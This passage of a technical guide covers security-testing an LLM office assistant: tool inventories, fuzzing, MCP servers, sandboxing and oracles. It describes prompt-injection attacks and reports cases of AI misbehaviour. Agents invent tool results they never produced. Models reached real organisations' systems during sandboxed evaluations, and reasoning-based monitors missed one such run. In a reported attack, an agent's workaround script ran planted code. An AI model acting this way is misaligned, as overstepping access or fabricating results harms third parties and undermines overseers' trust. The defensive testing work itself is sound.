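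An operator may also have told the agent not to discuss its tools. Willison credits Meta with not giving this instruction. An authorised tester who gets a refusal can ask the owner for the list. This is quicker than trying to get around the instruction, and it keeps the inventory separate from any test of whether the agent can keep its tools secret.

A convincing result doesn't prove that a tool exists, because an agent can make the result up. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, uses the term "execution hallucinations" for agents' claims to have completed steps they never carried out. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test that removed a tool the task required. Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls, invented quantities of emergency supplies and reported a submission number that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was missing. In another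 case, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and presented their conclusions as if they came from the missing one. These are selected cases, so they don't give an error rate.

Asking repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree is only a partial safeguard, because a model can repeat the same mistake, especially when a tool's name is easy to guess. *Just Ask* (2026) measured success by agreement when it questioned 41 commercial models about their system prompts. In one comparison with a known prompt, the recovered text matched in meaning.

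Even an accurate description of a tool may not reveal how it works. Meta's assistant had a tool that located objects in pictures, and Willison guessed that it ran Meta's separate image-segmentation software. He later heard that the tool called the model itself with a special system prompt. This changes a tester's list of input channels, because a picture sent to the tool enters a model's context again, along with any text in it.

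### Confirming a tool by its effect

To confirm a claimed tool, the tester needs an effect that the agent could not produce just by writing a plausible reply. A fresh random code in each request makes the effect easy to recognise and prevents confusion with earlier runs. For the office assistant, with a test account and the firm's permission, the checks could look like this:

| Tool | Observable check |
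|---|---|
| read_mail | The reply contains a code that the tester mailed to the test account |
| send_mail | A message with the code arrives in the tester's own mailbox |
| read_calendar | The reply contains a code from an event the tester created |
| create_event | An event with the code appears in the calendar |
| search_files | The reply contains a code that exists only in a planted test file |
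| fetch_page | The log of the tester's web server shows a request for an address containing the code |
| write_note | The assistant can supply the code in a new session |
| run_script | The reply contains the correct checksum of a long random text |

The checksum is there because many script results are easy to guess. Willison had Meta's assistant run Python to report the Python version, and it returned 3.9.25. The tool's description had already mentioned Python 3.9, so this is weaker evidence than the request in his server log. He also points out that ChatGPT may say it ran a command when it didn't, but it cannot fake the log in the activity panel. Where a product has such a log, the tester should rely on it over the agent's summary.

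An effect is stronger evidence of an ability than of a particular tool. A request in the web server's log may come from fetch_page or from a script that run_script executed. Details in the log can help tell them apart. The download request that Willison captured, for instance, was labeled as coming from ChatGPT.

The check may also reveal a restriction. When Willison asked ChatGPT to download from an address it had assembled itself, the agent reported an error indicating that the address had not yet appeared in the conversation. The inventory should record this restriction next to the tool, like any other guard on a sink.

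A failed check proves much less than a successful one. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* gives two reasons a check can fail even when the tool exists: the agent may choose a related tool, or it may choose the right one but shorten or rewrite the details of the request. A rewritten request could lose the random code. The tester should rephrase the request and retry several times, then mark the tool as "claimed, not confirmed" if nothing appears.

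Testers should treat missing log entries with the same caution. Datadog Security Labs changed the authentication settings of a Copilot Studio agent, and the expected log event did not appear. Unauthenticated conversations with Copilot Studio agents also produced no interaction event in the log. Before relying on a log, the tester should perform a known action and check that the log recorded it.

### Finding channels that are not tools

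A tool list covers only about half of the office assistant's channels. To look for the rest from outside the system, the tester places a harmless code where the agent might read it, then asks a question that the agent could answer only if it had read the code.

To test memory, the tester mentions the code in one session, removes it from every other place the agent can read, and asks for it in a new session. A correct answer shows that text was carried over, but not whether it was stored as a note, a summary or a copy of the conversation. The tester repeats the experiment with two accounts to check whether a second user can write to the same store. For image input, the tester can put the code in the picture itself. For error messages, the tester puts the code in the error text of their own server, then asks the agent to do something that will fail, such as opening a missing page on that server.

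Each positive result adds a row to the inventory with the same fields as a row built from source code, though the tester may have to infer the writer and the sinks. A negative result doesn't rule the channel out, because the agent may have read the planted code without using it in the reply. Tool schemas and skills are especially hard to test this way because an outsider usually can't edit them, so the tester has to ask the owner for a copy of the text or for one logged context from an ordinary run.

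## Generating test inputs and delivering them safely

An inventory lists the places where test inputs can go, but the choice of input depends on which part of the system the tester wants to reach. For example, an email to the office assistant passes through code that unpacks attachments and strips out HTML, then through the harness, and finally reaches the model. Random bytes can break the unpacking code but rarely affect the model, while a well-written sentence can affect the model but rarely breaks the unpacking code.

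### Random bytes and malformed files

Testers use random and malformed data to test the code that decodes files. In the office assistant, that code includes the attachment converter, the image decoder, the calendar-file importer and the code that extracts text from web pages. They might generate a document cut off halfway, an image whose header declares the wrong size, or a list nested ten thousand levels deep. Such files tend to expose crashes, hangs and missing limits on size or memory.

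It is best to feed test files straight to the decoder, because every run through the full agent needs at least one model call, which is slow and costs money. The tester then sends only the files that caused failures through the full agent, to see how it handles a failed conversion.

Blind changes work poorly on formats that protect their contents. *SeriCrypt* (2026) compares its framework for generating cryptographic protocol messages with the fuzzers AFLnet and ChatAFL on six protocols, with four hours for each. Most blind byte-level mutations failed the server's cryptographic checks. SeriCrypt changes individual fields while keeping the message cryptographically valid, and it reached the highest code coverage on all six protocols.

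Mutating the bytes of a sentence is also wasteful, even though sentences have no checksum. Suppose the seed is a 40-character line in an email, "Please move Thursday's meeting to 3 p.m." Replacing a random character with a random byte nearly always produces a typo, which doesn't stop the model from understanding the sentence, or an invalid character, which other software may remove before the model receives the text. About one replacement in 1,100 turns the 3 into a different digit. Changing Thursday to Tuesday requires deleting the h and replacing the r with an e. Even a fuzzer restricted to one deletion followed by one replacement would make this change only about once in 400,000 attempts, and the result would just be another ordinary request. Many more changes turn the sentence into gibberish, which the model usually ignores.

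Coverage feedback doesn't help much here, because a half-reworded sentence runs the same harness code as the original. Character-level changes, such as invisible characters or mixed writing directions, are still useful in a few tests of the code that handles input before it reaches the model.

### Values generated from a tool schema

A generator can use the types and limits in a tool schema to produce calls that are each wrong in one chosen way. For example, a create_event tool might take a title of 1 to 200 characters, a start time, a duration of 5 to 480 minutes and an optional list of guests.

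| Kind of value | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| On the limit | 5 or 480 minutes | Event created |
| Just outside the limit | 4 or 481 minutes | Rejected with a clear error |
| Wrong type | "sixty" as the duration | Rejected with a clear error |
| Missing required field | No start time | Rejected with a clear error |
| Empty required field | A title with no characters | Rejected with a clear error |
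| Missing optional field | No guest list | Event created |

The generator should change one thing at a time. If a call has three faults and the tool rejects it, the tester learns only that the tool checks for at least one of them.

Mismatches of this kind are common enough to be worth testing for. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a taxonomy of bugs, lists 14 issues in which a tool's declared schema did not match the inputs it received, because of wrong types, missing required fields or misread optional arguments. Another seven involved outdated interfaces and argument parsing, and five came from tools that logged an operation as successful when it had not had the intended effect. A test that reads only the tool's reply would count those five as passes, so after calling `create_event` the tester also has to check the calendar.

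A schema rarely specifies how fields relate to each other, so it may accept a meeting that ends before it starts, or a guest from outside the firm at a confidential meeting. It also provides little information for generating realistic values when a parameter is free text, as in search_files.

The model may never make some of these calls. It is unlikely, for example, to write "sixty" where the schema requires a number. A fault that only a direct call can trigger therefore matters less in a tool that only the harness can reach than on an MCP server, where anyone who can connect can send any call. Testers can put the same values into synthetic model outputs to see whether the harness checks them before running the tool.

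### Grammars and state models for multi-step exchanges

Some inputs are valid only at a certain point in an exchange. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2026) illustrates this with SMTP, the protocol for sending mail. The client first greets the server with its host name, and the server repeats that name in its reply. The client then gives the sender, the recipient and the text of the email, in that order. If a fuzzer replays a recorded exchange and damages the greeting, the server returns an error. The rest of the recording then arrives while the server is still waiting for a valid greeting, so it tests very little.

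A state model lists the states an exchange can reach and the messages that lead from one to the next, and a grammar describes the form of each message. Liggesmeyer and colleagues combine the two in an interaction grammar, which also marks who sends each message. They add constraints for rules a grammar cannot express, such as that both host names must match. Their program, FANDANGO, generates one party's messages, parses the other's replies, and uses the grammar to determine which messages can come next. It can also act as the server and return an error wherever the protocol allows one. Liggesmeyer and colleagues tested FANDANGO on five stateful programs and found that it could outperform AFLNET, which mutates recorded exchanges, in both code coverage and bugs found.

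The same approach suits the office assistant's travel server. Suppose a booking takes three calls: the assistant opens a basket and receives an identifier, adds a room, and confirms. The tester plays the server and varies the exchange:

- The identifier expires before the assistant adds the room.
- The room sells out between the second call and the third.
- The confirmation times out, although the server has made the booking.

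One constraint requires every later call to contain the identifier the server returned. Another allows at most one confirmed booking. The timeout tests the second constraint well, because an assistant that simply repeats the call may book two rooms.

Someone has to write the grammar, and the generator will not explore exchanges outside it. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that a grammar defines which inputs are allowed but does not necessarily determine the correct outputs. For an agent, the grammar can describe tool calls and results, but the free text around them needs another kind of check.

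### Natural-language requests and ToolFuzz

Inputs usually have to make sense to trigger failures of behaviour, such as the assistant booking the wrong Thursday, sending a contract to the wrong Anna, or following an instruction that a supplier quoted in an email. A language model can write thousands of plausible requests, emails and web pages to look for these failures.

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) fuzz-tests tool descriptions. Standard software tests are bad at finding errors in these descriptions because they are written in natural language. An agent uses the description to choose a tool's arguments, so a vague description can lead to wrong calls even if the tool's code is correct. ToolFuzz looks for requests that make a tool raise an error and requests that lead the agent to a wrong answer.

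The search for errors combines fuzzing, using made-up values from a library called Faker, with requests written by a language model. The search for wrong answers works as follows:

1. A language model writes a request with gaps, such as one for a type of venue and one for a city.
2. It fills each gap with phrases that mean the same, for example "SF" and "San Francisco".
3. The agent runs every version, and ToolFuzz records the tool's arguments and outputs.
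4. ToolFuzz checks whether the arguments are identical across the versions, and then whether the outputs are.
5. A language model answers the same requests, and a majority vote picks the expected answer. A model then rates how similar the agent's answers are to it on a scale from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold.
6. ToolFuzz reports a failure only if the arguments differ, the outputs differ and the rating is too low.

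Requiring all of these reduces false alarms. A news search, for example, may return different results for identical arguments, so a difference in output alone is weak evidence of a problem. However, ToolFuzz misses a tool description that misleads the agent in the same way every time, because the arguments are then identical.

Milev and colleagues tested 32 public tools from the LangChain framework and 35 tools of their own, using agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to write test requests directly, once from the tool's description alone and once with the source code as well.

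| Method | Requests tried for errors | Unique errors | Requests tried for wrong answers | Reported failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with description | 28,824 | 38 | 7,308 | 124 | 11 |
| GPT-4o with description and code | 20,440 | 42 | 9,701 | 178 | 15 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 |

The abstract's claim that ToolFuzz identifies 20 times as many erroneous inputs applies only to wrong answers. ToolFuzz found about as many unique errors as the simpler methods but used only a ninth to a sixth as many requests. The methods also found different errors, so running more than one generator is worthwhile. Among the LangChain tools, ToolFuzz found 8 with HTTP errors, compared with 5 and 4 for the other methods, but only 3 with output-parsing errors, compared with 9 and 10.

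Milev and colleagues checked ToolFuzz's 1,156 reported wrong answers by hand and found that 534 (46%) were false alarms. A tester has to allow time for this checking. The other 622 were real failures, counted by request, and one gap in a tool's description can cause many of them.

An agent using a search tool for PubMed, a database of medical papers, was asked for cancer papers from 2020. It returned one from 2024 because it had put the year among the search words. PubMed has its own syntax for dates, but the tool's description omitted it. Once Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the description, the agent found a paper from 2020.

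They also had a language model rewrite tool descriptions using the failing requests as examples. The agent completed 30.42% of file-management tasks with the rewritten description of a terminal tool, up from 21.53%. It completed 25.38% with a description rewritten without the examples. The models date from 2024. A newer model might already know PubMed's date syntax, but it would be less likely to guess the conventions of a small firm's own tools.

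### Fuzzing MCP servers

The most direct way to test an MCP server is to send it calls without an agent. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers on the public internet this way, using a scanner called Corvus. Corvus tests the server's message parser by sending malformed protocol messages, such as one with an incorrect version number. It also calls each exposed tool with strings containing characters that have special meaning to a command shell. In another test, Corvus hides the definition of a fake tool inside a parameter value, then requests the tool list to check whether the definition appears there.

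Corvus also checks whether a server changes its tools after a client has connected. It records each tool's name and a fingerprint of its schema, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and then requests the list again. It counts any unannounced difference as a finding. A server that waits a day before changing its tools would pass, so a tester should also compare the list with the dated copy in the inventory.

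These tests need the operator's permission and some care, because Corvus may call an arbitrary tool to see whether the list changes. On the office assistant's travel server, such a call could book a room.

The libraries that servers and clients share may also contain faults. *MCPGuard* (2026) looks for places where MCP software development kits depart from the protocol. A fault in one of these kits could affect every server built on it, so the tester should record library versions with the results.

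The tester needs to include a model in the test to find out what a server does to an agent. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) builds each test from a scenario, a family of attacks and a variant of the prompt, and runs it against one or more versions of a server. It records the protocol messages and checks the resulting behaviour with "objective validators". The number of tests in such a design is the product of the number of choices for each part, so it grows quickly.

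### Covering combinations with fewer tests

Suppose the tester wants to place a sentence in the office assistant's input and vary five things: the channel, the user's task, the position of the sentence, the amount of text around it and the language. With four values for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Pairwise testing instead picks a small set of tests in which every value of one parameter occurs at least once with every value of every other parameter. Here 16 tests are enough:

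| Test | Channel | User's task | Position | Surrounding text | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail | Summarize | Title | Three lines | English |
| 2 | Mail | Draft a reply | Start | One page | Chinese |
| 3 | Mail | Book a meeting | Middle | Ten pages | French |
| 4 | Mail | Find a price | End | One paragraph | Arabic |
| 5 | Calendar entry | Summarize | Start | One paragraph | French |
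| 6 | Calendar entry | Draft a reply | Title | Ten pages | Arabic |
| 7 | Calendar entry | Book a meeting | End | One page | English |
| 8 | Calendar entry | Find a price | Middle | Three lines | Chinese |
| 9 | Web page | Summarize | Middle | One page | Arabic |
| 10 | Web page | Draft a reply | End | Three lines | French |
| 11 | Web page | Book a meeting | Title | One paragraph | Chinese |
| 12 | Web page | Find a price | Start | Ten pages | English |
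| 13 | Saved note | Summarize | End | Ten pages | Chinese |
| 14 | Saved note | Draft a reply | Middle | One paragraph | English |
| 15 | Saved note | Book a meeting | Start | Three lines | Arabic |
| 16 | Saved note | Find a price | Title | One page | French |

Five parameters with four values each form 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160. Each test covers 10 combinations, one per pair, so covering all 160 requires at least 16 tests.

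The argument for testing only pairs of values rests on studies of past failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarizes studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, and none or almost none needed more than six. For a web server, LogiGear Magazine reports that a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer caused almost 90%. On these figures, pairwise tests would catch about 70% of the web server's failures, plus any others whose combinations happened to be in the test set.

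The pairwise tests in the table can miss a failure that depends on three values together. Suppose the assistant fails only when the sentence comes at the end of a ten-page web page. Test 10 places it at the end of a web page, test 12 uses a ten-page web page, and test 13 places it at the end of ten pages in a saved note. No test combines all three values. The 16 tests cover 160 of the 640 possible triples, and covering every triple takes 64 tests.

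Impossible combinations cause further gaps. If the calendar cuts off long entries, test 6 won't run as planned. Each pair occurs only once in the table, so dropping the test would lose all ten of its pairs, and the tester has to cover those that are still possible in other tests. Pairwise testing also misses values that nobody listed, and it doesn't cover the order of events unless the tester makes order a parameter.

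An agent may fail on only some runs of the same test, which the figures for conventional software do not cover. If a pair of values causes a failure in only 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it. Ten runs reduce this to about 3%, assuming that the runs are independent. Running each of the sixteen tests ten times takes 160 runs, still far fewer than 1,024.

### Placing the input in its channel

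To test how the assistant handles a supplier's email, the tester should send it an email. Pasting the text into the chat box instead would bypass the code that converts mail. It would also give the text the user's role, so the assistant might be right to follow it.

Each channel needs its own method of delivery:

- **Mail and calendar.** The tester sends the message or invitation from an outside address to a test account.
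- **Web pages.** The tester puts the page on a local server and gives the assistant a task that requires reading it.
- **Saved notes.** The tester has the sub-agent save the text in one session and then starts another. Writing directly to the store is quicker, but it skips any checks in write_note.
- **Tool results and errors.** A stub, which is a replacement that imitates a tool, returns the text in the tool's usual format.
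- **Tool descriptions.** The tester runs a copy of the MCP server and edits its descriptions.

Tool descriptions are worth the extra work. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports that in the MCPTox benchmark, attacks using planted descriptions succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most susceptible agent.

The input also needs ordinary content around it. A real supplier's email has a subject line, a greeting, a signature and perhaps four earlier messages underneath. If an email contains only the test sentence, the model may give that sentence more weight than it would in a long thread, or treat the message as suspicious. Either way, the result would be weak evidence of how the model handles real mail.

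After each run, the tester checks the logged context for the test text. If the text is missing, the converter may have removed it or the agent may never have opened the message. The tester should record such a run as undelivered, not as a pass. This can affect many runs, as Wu and colleagues found before they repaired their requests.

### Running a harmless control

A control is a second version of the test that differs only in the element under study. Suppose an email asks the assistant to add an outside address to a meeting. The control email has the same sender, layout and length, but only mentions that the person at this address attended last year. If the assistant adds the address in 6 of 20 test runs and none of 20 control runs, the instruction is probably the cause. If it also adds the address in 5 control runs, it may be inviting anyone whose address appears in the email, which is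 still a fault but needs a different fix.

The control also shows whether the assistant can still do its job. An assistant that refuses every task would pass any test for unwanted actions but fail to book the meeting in the control. For malformed tool results, the control is a valid result of similar size. *SSCBench* (2026), a related benchmark, addresses whether fault-injection tests, which deliberately cause failures, are valid evidence about agents that use tools.

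### Isolating the test

A successful test may make the assistant send mail, delete files or run a script. The tester therefore has to run it where these actions can't reach anyone. For the office assistant, the replacements might look like this:

| Part of the assistant | Replacement during the test |
|---|---|
| read_mail, read_calendar, search_files | A copy with invented people and documents |
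| send_mail | A stub that records the message and reports success |
| create_event | A disposable calendar that sends no invitations |
| fetch_page | A local server with saved and generated pages |
| write_note | A separate store, reset before each test |
| run_script | A disposable container without network access |
| Travel server | A stub with the real server's tool descriptions |

Stubs have to behave plausibly. If the send_mail stub always fails, the assistant may try to send the message with run_script, a workaround that the tester caused. The stub should also reject whatever the real tool rejects. Writing stubs by hand takes time, so a tester can have a language model simulate the tools instead. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), another model simulated all the tool calls in some tests of a deliberately misaligned model. Simulated results can contradict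 each other over a long run, for example when a deleted file reappears, so a tester should check them before blaming the agent.

The copied files should contain dummy secrets, such as a fake password with a unique random marker in each file. If a marker appears in the arguments of send_mail or in an address passed to fetch_page, the tester knows that data leaked and which file it came from. The tester should also search for common encodings of each marker, since an agent can alter a password before sending it.

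Traces need to cover every model call, the arguments and results of every tool call, and every attempted connection, including blocked ones. The harness's log alone isn't enough, because a script started by run_script can open connections that appear only in the container or network logs.

The network should block all traffic by default. Anthropic's guidance for outside firms that test its models' hacking abilities allows only the connection to the model's interface. It also calls for keeping the access keys for that interface outside the test environment, so an agent that searches the environment for passwords can't find a real one.

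### The July 2026 disclosure

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests that should have had no internet access. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found such access in six, four of which involved the same organisation. Its partner Irregular had supplied the test environment. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company's knowledge.

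The earliest of these runs dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the activity. There were six such runs among 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026. A later assessment by the company added it as the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as severe as the four.

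Testing the connection beforehand would have taken much less effort. Anthropic says that measures such as live monitoring and careful checks of all internet access paths before the tests could have revealed the problem sooner. On the office assistant, the tester can try to reach their own outside server from inside the test environment, once through fetch_page and once from a script. Both attempts should fail and appear in the network log. The tester should first run the same probe with the connection open, because a broken probe would also fail to connect. Anthropic now requires such checks before every evaluation, because a setting that was correct last week may have changed.

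Under the guidance, testers should also confirm that the task is solvable. When a target is offline, agents often look for other ways to complete the task, which may take them outside the test. Invented names can also cause confusion, as when a fictional company in Anthropic's tests had the same name as a real website. Testers can avoid this by using domain endings reserved for testing, such as ".test", which no real site can use.

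Anthropic also now advises that prompts state which systems and actions are in scope and give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The earlier prompts described the environment instead, and the description was false. An instruction stays valid even if the network is misconfigured.

Neither wording is a substitute for blocking network access. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it withdrew such strong claims about what the models believed and found that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. In repeated runs from one incident, clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

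In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, caught the behaviour reliably. An alarm on the office assistant should therefore respond to attempted connections and tool arguments, whatever reason the agent gives for them.

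## Judging a run when model outputs vary

After each run, the tester uses the reply, trace, network log and any calendar changes to decide whether the assistant failed. An assistant can do harm without crashing, so the tester needs different oracles (ways of recognizing a failure) from those of a conventional fuzzer. The assistant may also behave differently next time, so the tester has to repeat the run before estimating how often it fails.

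### How model output differs from a software interface

The differences are easiest to see next to an ordinary function, such as the code behind create_event, which adds an entry to the calendar.

| | The code behind create_event | The model that decides what to book |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The schema allows 5 to 480 minutes | No document defines a good reply to a supplier who wants to move a meeting |
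| Acceptable answers | One correct entry for each call | Thursday at 2 p.m. and Friday at 10 a.m. may both be fine |
| Same input again | The same entry | Friday this time, Thursday the next |
| Failure | An error message or a crash | A polite confirmation for the wrong Thursday |
| Instructions and data | A title is only a title, whatever it says | The user's request and the supplier's email arrive in one text |
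| Fixes | A new length limit affects one field | Retraining against one attack may change how the model handles other requests |

Huo and colleagues add that which answers are acceptable can depend on who is asking, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same question. A check on the reply has to accept both answers and still reject wrong ones.

Attack results also vary between runs. The security company Pangea held a public prompt-injection contest in March 2025, with more than 800 participants and nearly 330,000 attempts. *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (BetaNews, 2025) reports that attempts that had failed could later succeed with identical text. A tester who discards an input after one failed attempt may therefore be discarding a working attack.

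An experiment in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) illustrates the last row of the table. Researchers ran two attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 for the first copy and 4,282 for the second. They then tried three new attacks on both copies, and the worst hijacked the first copy in 19 of 40 tasks and the second in 11. The researchers think the larger set consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. With 40 tasks the gap could be chance, although the larger set also did worse in three of the four set-ups they tried. Standard hardening can also teach the agent to quit whenever data looks suspicious, leaving the user's task undone.

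None of these differences is absolute. Conventional multithreaded programs can give different results for the same input, and programmers have long complained of "flaky" tests that pass or fail without any change to the code. A search engine's ranking has no complete specification either. Conventional programs can also produce wrong output without crashing, a problem that was deliberately left out of the 1989 Unix study.

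Ordinary software can also confuse instructions with data. In SQL injection, a program pastes a user's text into a database command, and the database executes part of that text. Programmers prevent this by sending the user's text separately from the command. The nearest equivalent for a model is the role attached to each message, but a role only makes the model less likely to follow instructions that appear in data.

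Much of an agent's output is as easy to check as any program's. For example, a request to call create_event contains a date, a duration and a guest list, and a tester can compare each with the expected value.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice the outputs of hosted models still vary.

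Horace He explains why model outputs vary in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size, which can slightly change how the results are rounded. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

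A common explanation for varying outputs is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He rejects this because a model generating text typically uses no operation whose result depends on that order. If the server received exactly the same set of requests, it would return exactly the same answers.

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Someone who sent the prompt only 100 times would have had about a 55% chance of seeing the rarer version.

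He then replaced the code with a version that keeps the order of additions fixed for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this code took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard code. Testers who run the model on their own machines can do the same, but they also have to use the same hardware for every run. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors can change the output too. In reasoning models, a small early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning.

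Repeatable arithmetic helps a tester reproduce a failure, but it doesn't make a single run representative. The deployed assistant will receive the same hostile email on another date or below another message, and either change can alter what it does when the choice is close. Testers should also keep the temperature that the product uses, because a test at temperature zero is a test of a different configuration. Huo and colleagues point out that current test frameworks offer little support for replaying an agent's run, so it is worth saving every model output and tool result.

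### Observable effects

The most reliable oracle checks for a change outside the model, such as an altered file or a dummy secret in an outgoing message, because such a change needs the least interpretation. The tester records the state of the mailbox, calendar, files and notes before the run, compares it with the state afterwards, and then searches the outgoing traffic for the planted markers. VeriGrey, by Zhang and colleagues, uses an oracle of this kind and saves a test as a vulnerability if the agent has carried out the injected task.

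False alarms come mainly from legitimate changes. If the user asked the assistant to email a supplier a price list that contains a marker, the marker in the outgoing email is not a leak. The tester therefore has to write down before the run which changes the task permits. Leftovers from an earlier run can also look like a new failure if the tester did not reset the environment.

This oracle misses effects in places the tester doesn't monitor. It also misses a secret the agent has paraphrased, since a search for the marker finds only exact copies and the encodings the tester thought of. Some effects appear only in a later session, through a saved note. A false price in the reply changes no file, but the user may act on it.

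The tester also has to check that the assistant completed the user's own task. Help Net Security describes a test of PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags. PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a rival defence, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks. A tester who checked only for the injected action would have rated PromptGuard above its rival.

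### Checks on the trace

A trace check applies a rule to the recorded tool calls. Rules for the office assistant might include these:

- Every recipient of send_mail appears in the user's request or in the firm's address book.
- One request leads to at most one booking.
- The assistant calls run_script only if the user's task needs a script.

Such rules catch attempts that the test environment blocked and that therefore had no observable effect. But few teams automate them. Huo and colleagues observe that platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse display traces but are separate from the frameworks in which developers write their tests. As a result, developers seldom turn what they notice in a trace into a check that runs regularly.

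Strict rules cause false alarms because an agent can reach a good result in several ways. A rule that requires read_calendar before create_event would fail a run in which the user had already named a free hour. Forbidding a few harmful calls is usually safer than prescribing the whole sequence.

Trace checks miss harm inside a permitted call, such as a message sent to the right person with the wrong price. They can also miss what a script does once it is running. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The agent refused to run an unfamiliar program it had downloaded and wrote its own small script instead. That script loaded a file the attacker had planted, so the attacker's code ran anyway. Someone reading only the tool calls might have praised the agent's caution. A log of the files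 the script loaded could have exposed the attack.

### Comparing related runs

Sometimes the tester doesn't know the right answer but knows how the answers to two related inputs should compare. Metamorphic testing checks whether they do. If the assistant has to find the cheapest of five offers, it should choose the same supplier after the tester reverses the order of the emails, adds an unrelated newsletter or doubles every price. The harmless control is the same kind of comparison, because the assistant should invite the same guests whether or not the email contains a planted request.

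Differential testing gives the same input to two systems that ought to agree. The tester might run two models in the same harness, or compare the assistant's list of free hours with the output of a short calendar script. A disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong, so someone has to check.

Random variation is the main source of false alarms here. Suppose Thursday and Friday are both acceptable, and the assistant picks Friday in 10% of runs and Thursday in the rest. Two runs on the same email then disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. A tester who changes the email and compares one run of each version will see a difference 18% of the time even if the change has no effect. The tester should first measure how often runs on the original email disagree, using many runs, and treat only a higher rate of disagreement as a finding. Alternatively, the tester can compare something that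 shouldn't vary, such as whether the chosen hour was free.

Comparing outputs misses errors that they share. If the assistant always reads 3/4 as 4 March when the supplier means 3 April, neither reordering the emails nor comparing against a second model that reads dates the same way will reveal the error.

### A model as judge

Some failures concern meaning, such as a summary that leaves out the supplier's main condition. No simple rule detects these, and people can't read thousands of replies, so testers often have another language model grade the runs. A model judge is the least reliable of the common oracles, because its own output varies and it has no complete specification.

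In the ToolFuzz study, whose procedure included a judge, 46% of the reported wrong answers were false alarms. Milev and colleagues did not measure how many wrong answers the procedure missed. A newer judge may do better, but a tester shouldn't assume so without measuring it.

Judges also miss failures. A judge that reads the agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake, as happened with the monitors that missed the Mythos 5 incident. A judge that reads the hostile email may also follow the instructions in it. It helps to show the judge only the user's request and the tool calls, and to ask it a narrow question, such as whether the agent sent a message to anyone the user had not named.

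Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are real failures, and the judge detects 90% of failures but also flags 5% of good runs. It flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 50 of the 990 good runs, so only about 15% of the runs it flags are real failures. Counting all 59 flagged runs as failures would give a failure rate of 5.9%, when the true rate is 1%.

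The tester can correct for this if the judge's error rates are known. If f is the share of runs flagged, a the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate, then the estimated failure rate is

(f − a) / (d − a).

The corrected estimate here is (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 1%. But it is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the tester had put that rate at 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would have been 2.2%. For rare failures, it is better to have a person read every flagged run.

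To measure the judge's errors, people have to label a set of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Asking the judge the same question repeatedly measures only its consistency. The labeled set should contain enough known failures, planted if necessary, because a random sample may contain almost none. The tester should report misses and false alarms separately. Overall agreement is misleading, since if 1% of runs are failures, a judge that passes everything agrees with the human labels 99% of the time.

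The runs that the judge passed need checking too. In the example, the judge passed 941 runs, one of which was a failure. Reading 100 of them at random gives about an 11% chance of finding that failure.

### How many runs are enough

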